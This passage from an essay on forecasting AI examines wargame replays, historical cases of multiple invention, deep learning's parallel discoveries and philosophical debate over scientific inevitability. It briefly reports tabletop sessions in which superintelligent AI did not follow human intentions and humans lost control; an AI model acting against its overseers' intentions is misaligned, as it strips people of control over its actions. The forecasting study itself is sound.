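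Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and client reports for the rest, so "often" and "usually" mostly reflect impressions rather than counts.

Playing more games with the same rules can't correct errors in the rules. In the climate scientists' formula M + I/n, 43 games make the chance term I/n small but don't change M, the error from the model itself. Reducing M would require games by designers who disagree about how governments and AI companies behave.

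### Replaying from one starting point

The AI Futures Project's game is closer to a parallel replay because every session starts from the same point. It is April 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes more than 30 sessions of this four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. Cyberattacks happened in every session, and most sessions ended with superintelligence. The AI followed human intentions in some sessions but not in others. Taiwan was invaded in some sessions, and a few escalated to a world war.

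This is some evidence that the story's events after April 2027 could easily go another way. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence was coming regardless, because every session begins with AI already speeding up research. The game also doesn't independently confirm the scenario, because *AI 2027* drew on earlier sessions and the game takes its starting point from the scenario.

When runs from the same starting point end differently, as the eight worlds of the music-market experiment did, they show that outcomes are unpredictable. To measure the effect of a decision, organisers would have to vary it deliberately. They could run the game until the committee's vote, save its state, and have many new groups continue from there, with each group randomly assigned either a vote to race or a vote to slow down.

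If humans lost control in 60% of games after a vote to race and 30% after a vote to slow down, such an experiment would need about 53 games for each vote to detect the difference reliably. The total of 106 is more than twice the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*. Facilitators could reduce the number needed by recording the odds of disaster just before the final dice roll. A game with a 30% chance of disaster would then count as 0.3 instead of 0 or 1, which removes the luck of that roll from the results.

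Language models could also replace the players, making hundreds of replays practical. But copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their games could have similar outcomes and still poorly predict what a real committee would do. Organisers could check for this by having people and several different models play from the same saved game. If the models raced much more often than the people did, their games would be poor evidence about how the committee would vote. They might still help estimate the effect of the vote, provided the difference in outcomes between slowing down and racing was similar in both sets of games.

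## What historical analogies show about inevitability

Games and scenarios replay imagined events, but history comes closer to a real replay when two people work on the same problem without knowing of each other. If both succeed, the invention did not depend on either of them, and the gap between their dates suggests how much later it would have come if the first had given up.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

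In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, that nobody can know it in advance, and that it does not depend on a single inventor. In most cases, the independent discoveries or inventions came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Some gaps were much shorter, as when Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray.

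*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) says the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases of parallel discovery in 1961. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) gives 264, which Merton had examined in detail with Elinor Barber. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to fierce disputes over who was first, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought the share fell because scientists had learned to expect parallel discoveries and so suspected theft less often. The psychologist Dean Simonton later pooled several lists into 1,546 cases, which *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) takes as evidence that inventors are close to interchangeable.

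A list of multiple discoveries, however long, doesn't show how common they are. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, instead looked for studies that started from a whole population of ideas. Potter went through 190 major inventions from Wikipedia's timeline.

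| Ideas counted | Share with parallel work |
|---|---|
| US patents applied for from 1996 to 2012 | about 0.02% |
| Research projects of academics surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| Major inventions, 1800 to 1970 | 38% to 55% |

The 1966 figure comes from a survey in which 1.2% of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumed the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, and so doubled the percentage. The patent figure counts only formal disputes over who invented first, so it may miss many parallel inventions.

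Importance probably explains much of the difference between the last row and the others, because more people work on inventions that many people want. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

The average recorded gap between inventors of the same thing understates how much later the invention would have come without the first inventor. Once the first inventor publishes, others learn of the result and stop, so the record includes a rival who needed another eight hours but usually omits one who needed another eight years.

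### The same invention, from the same background

Potter's range of 38% to 55% comes from using a strict and a loose definition of a parallel. In 72 of the 190 cases, several people succeeded or nearly did. The count rises to 105 if it includes serious failures and workable descriptions, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that he probably never built.

Even successful inventions with the same name may be less alike than they sound. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. But Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, describes Edison's contribution as a better filament, made of bamboo, for a bulb that Sawyer and Man had already developed. Edison may therefore have been the only inventor of a bulb with a bamboo filament, even though several people invented electric light bulbs.

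Some inventors also copied others. Thomas Hancock began work on vulcanised rubber after studying one of Charles Goodyear's samples. Potter tried to exclude such cases, but he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.

A shared background is harder to exclude as an explanation for simultaneous discoveries. Several scientists discovered the conservation of energy at about the same time, which INSEAD Knowledge traces to recent scientific advances, a general concern with engines and a school of German philosophy. Suppose a background condition has a 50% chance of holding, and ten teams each have a 20% chance of making a discovery if it does, but no chance otherwise. When the condition holds, at least one team succeeds 89% of the time, and if a given team succeeds, there is an 87% chance that at least one other does too. Across all possible histories, the discovery happens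 only 45% of the time because half of them lack the condition, even though it looks almost certain in the histories where the condition holds.

Wars give some idea of what happens when scientists stop sharing a background. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans hardly worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stumped by a problem for 20 years and asked everyone he could think of at home about it, then found that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems. These cases suggest that isolated communities drift apart in what they study, but not that either side would have missed the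 most important results, which may have crossed the border or occurred to people on both sides.

### Deep learning's main steps

There are documented cases of different researchers making the same advance for several of the steps towards today's AI. Researchers invented backpropagation, for example, more than once. In 1985 and 1986 alone, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and a team of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams each published a version.

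The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its data, is about as clear a case of near-simultaneous discovery as the field offers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper on it in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at Google DeepMind posted essentially the same method less than a month later.

Very deep networks are a less clear example. In May 2015 a Swiss group introduced highway networks, in which signals can bypass layers through adjustable gates. In December a Microsoft team introduced residual networks, in which the bypasses have no gates, and described the Swiss work as concurrent. Two groups thus introduced the general idea within seven months of each other, but only the Microsoft team introduced the simpler version that became standard.

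No one is known to have invented the transformer independently of the Google researchers who published it in June 2017. A month earlier, a Facebook team had published a translation model that also avoided reading a sentence strictly word by word, but it used sliding windows over neighbouring words. Nobody can tell whether Facebook or anyone else would soon have invented the transformer on their own, because everyone could read Google's paper once it was published.

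Within days of each other in January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI described how they had used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. They worked separately, but OpenAI had released such a model four months earlier, so both already knew it could be done.

All of these teams drew on much the same published research, and the recent ones used similar chips. Their near-ties are good evidence that removing any one team would not have delayed the field much, but they don't show what would have happened if graphics chips had arrived 20 years later.

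### How the comparison changes the wait

Suppose an Automated Coder needs one more idea, and the team closest to finding it breaks up. A forecaster might estimate the delay by treating the idea as an ordinary research result. If someone else has a 2.5% chance of finding it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or 60%, and the median wait is 27 years. For an important idea, Clancy suggests 10% a year as an illustration, which lowers the chance of a 20-year gap to 12% and the median wait to under seven years. If the idea is more like the variational autoencoder, the wait is a few weeks.

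Which comparison fits best depends on what the missing idea is like. The wait seems likely to be shortest if developers already know what they need, since several companies would be racing to find it. Clancy thinks ideas are fragile when people see their importance only afterwards, because few researchers look for them. Potter's list is weak evidence against this. It includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, and parallel invention was still common, but he did not analyse those inventions separately from the rest.

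### Did science have to reach its present results?

Philosophers of science debate the larger question of whether any successful science would have reached the same results as ours. Inevitabilists think it would, at least for well-established results. Contingentists think an equally successful science could have looked very different. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin 2013) sets out the main positions.

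The physicist Sheldon Glashow believes that intelligent aliens would arrive at physical laws equivalent to ours. The best argument for this view is that further measurements keep correcting mistakes, since electrons have the same charge whoever measures it. The philosopher Howard Sankey grants that individual results can be wrong and that funding and instruments affect what scientists find, but he expects such accidents to stop mattering over time.

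Andrew Pickering argues that physics could have been just as successful without quarks if particle accelerators had not displaced older instruments. On his account, scientists adjust their theories, their instruments and their understanding of the instruments until all three fit the data, and they could have arrived at a different combination that also fit. Ian Hacking, who named the contingentist and inevitabilist camps, takes a position between them. He argues that scientists could have asked different questions, but that once they ask a question and answer it successfully, the answer is in some sense inevitable.

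*Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility* (Kidd, 2015) argues against inevitabilism with a dilemma. The claim that quarks were inevitable given the same questions, instruments and institutions says very little, because near-identical investigations give near-identical results. To claim that quarks were inevitable without those conditions, someone would need to know all the ways those conditions could have turned out, which no human does.

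Kidd rejects the demand that critics first build an alternative science. He argues that this would take generations of funded researchers, so the critics' failure to do it proves nothing. He is right about that, but he goes too far in concluding that humility requires some form of contingentism. If nobody can know that a result was inevitable, it may be just as hard to know that it wasn't, and a humble person can leave the matter open.

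Martin argues that the two camps disagree less about how much of science is contingent than about which parts are contingent and what those parts depend on. In AI, whether a machine can do all of a company's coding may be a fixed fact about the world, like the charge of the electron, but the year someone builds it and the way its developers train it to report its mistakes are not fixed. Arguments that science converges therefore give much stronger support to the claim that an Automated Coder is possible than to any claim about when it will be built or what character it will have.

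### Judging the histories that didn't happen

The philosopher Veli Virmajoki proposes that a feature of science is more contingent the more plausible a history without it is. To assess a feature, one imagines that something earlier had gone differently, works out step by step what would have followed, and judges how plausible the result is.

Luca Tambolo argues that people judge alternative histories by the science they already accept. If he is right, histories without some feature of present science would nearly always seem implausible, so this measure would rate almost everything in science as inevitable, whether or not it was.

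In *Forever Trusting Who We Are* (Futures of Science, 2020), Virmajoki gives several replies to the objection. Present theories imply only that scientists who used suitable methods would have reached them. Felix Ehrenhaft, a contemporary of Robert Millikan, got a different value for the electric charge, and if he had been the only one studying it, the correct value might have taken longer to emerge. Virmajoki also argues that a judgment of inevitability is only as trustworthy as the theories behind it, and that even the best theories deserve some doubt because successful ones have turned out false before.

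These replies make the limits of the measure clearer but make it less useful, because a judgment of inevitability that is only as reliable as today's theories mostly reflects how much people believe those theories.

The same problem would affect a counterfactual history of AI without transformers. Researchers today know how well transformers work after years of investment, but they know rival designs mainly from small, poorly funded trials, so the rivals will look implausible even if equal investment would have made them just as good. Forecasters could reduce this bias by reading what researchers wrote before 2017, though those researchers could also have been wrong about what was possible.

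### The atomic bomb ten years early

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use an imagined history to argue that a technology's effects depend on when and where it arrives. In actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and offered it to the British War Office, which rejected it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan weeks later. A long arms race with the Soviet Union followed.

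Virmajoki and Laakkonen then suppose that the physics had been worked out in the early 1930s. The bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as Hitler came to power and Japan expanded in Asia. They are fairly confident that the rest of the century would have looked drastically different, but they don't claim to know how. Countries might have used the weapons early, or fear of them might have prevented a larger war.

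For AI, they infer that forecasters need one set of scenarios for the technology and another for the world around it, and should test each technology scenario against several world scenarios. For example, a major breakthrough might come during a global economic crisis, or one country might control most of the development. This advice is sensible and applies to the character question as well as to war. The same half-reliable model could get months of testing in a calm year but only days in a tense one.

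One weakness of the thought experiment is that the bomb's date depended partly on its context. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project because it was at war and feared a German bomb. Had the physics come earlier, it might not have led to a bomb in the 1930s if no government had been willing to pay for one. Forecasters who combine the two sets of scenarios therefore can't treat every pairing as equally likely.

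### Slow dynamos and broken trends

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve quickly, but argue that organisations will adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

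Fission led to a bomb in less than seven years. Fewer people had to change what they did for the bomb than for the dynamo, because one government ran the bomb project, while thousands of separate owners had to rebuild their factories to use electric power. An Automated Coder is closer to the bomb in this respect, because the question of when it will arrive concerns a single company that both builds and uses the AI. The dynamo may still be relevant inside that company, since reorganising the engineers' work around the AI could take longer than automating the writing of code. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the dynamo fits the wider economy better.

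The historian Nils Gilman distrusts extrapolation from any past trend. In *Thinking Historically about the Future* (2026), he argues that slow structural forces, people's choices, and accidents all help cause every outcome. The coronavirus emerged just before an American election and just as mRNA vaccines had become practical, and no trend line included that combination. He also cites the American modernisation theorists of the 1950s and 1960s, who identified forces that had shaped the West and assumed that they would lead every other country to the same outcome.

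Gilman's alternative is to assess the structural forces first, then use scenarios to explore how choices and accidents might interact with them. His warning applies to compute-trend models, most of which contain only the structural part. But he gives no way to tell which trends will break. He himself calls some structural forces, including climate change, "inexorable", and people who extrapolated the growth in AI time horizons have so far been more accurate than those who expected it to slow by now.

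A real general pattern can also mislead people about a particular case. Virmajoki gives the example of Galileo in Futures of Science's *Counterfactual histories and possible futures*. Galileo's condemnation seems to fit a pattern of authorities suppressing unwelcome research, but personal relationships and serious doubts about his arguments also contributed. Someone who knew only the pattern might wrongly conclude that the Church would have condemned him whatever else had happened.

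### One outcome, two explanations

Suppose one historian believes the nuclear arms race was path dependent, in that the bomb was certain to lead to one if it arrived during a world war and certain not to if it arrived in peacetime. Another believes timing made no difference and the chance of an arms race was 50% either way. The bomb arrived in wartime and an arms race followed. That result had a probability of 1 under the first theory and ½ under the second, so it seems to favour path dependence by two to one.

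However, the first historian chose the direction of the effect after seeing the result. In 1940 someone could just as well have argued that wartime allies would agree to share control of the bomb, while suspicious countries at peace would race to build more. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an arms race in the actual, wartime case under path dependence was also ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the outcome favours neither explanation.

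More cases would separate the effects of timing from those of later conditions, provided that the timing varied and the later conditions were similar. When several inventors work on the same invention in parallel, historians have some evidence about whether it would have arrived without any one of them. But there is only one history of how the invention affected the world afterwards.
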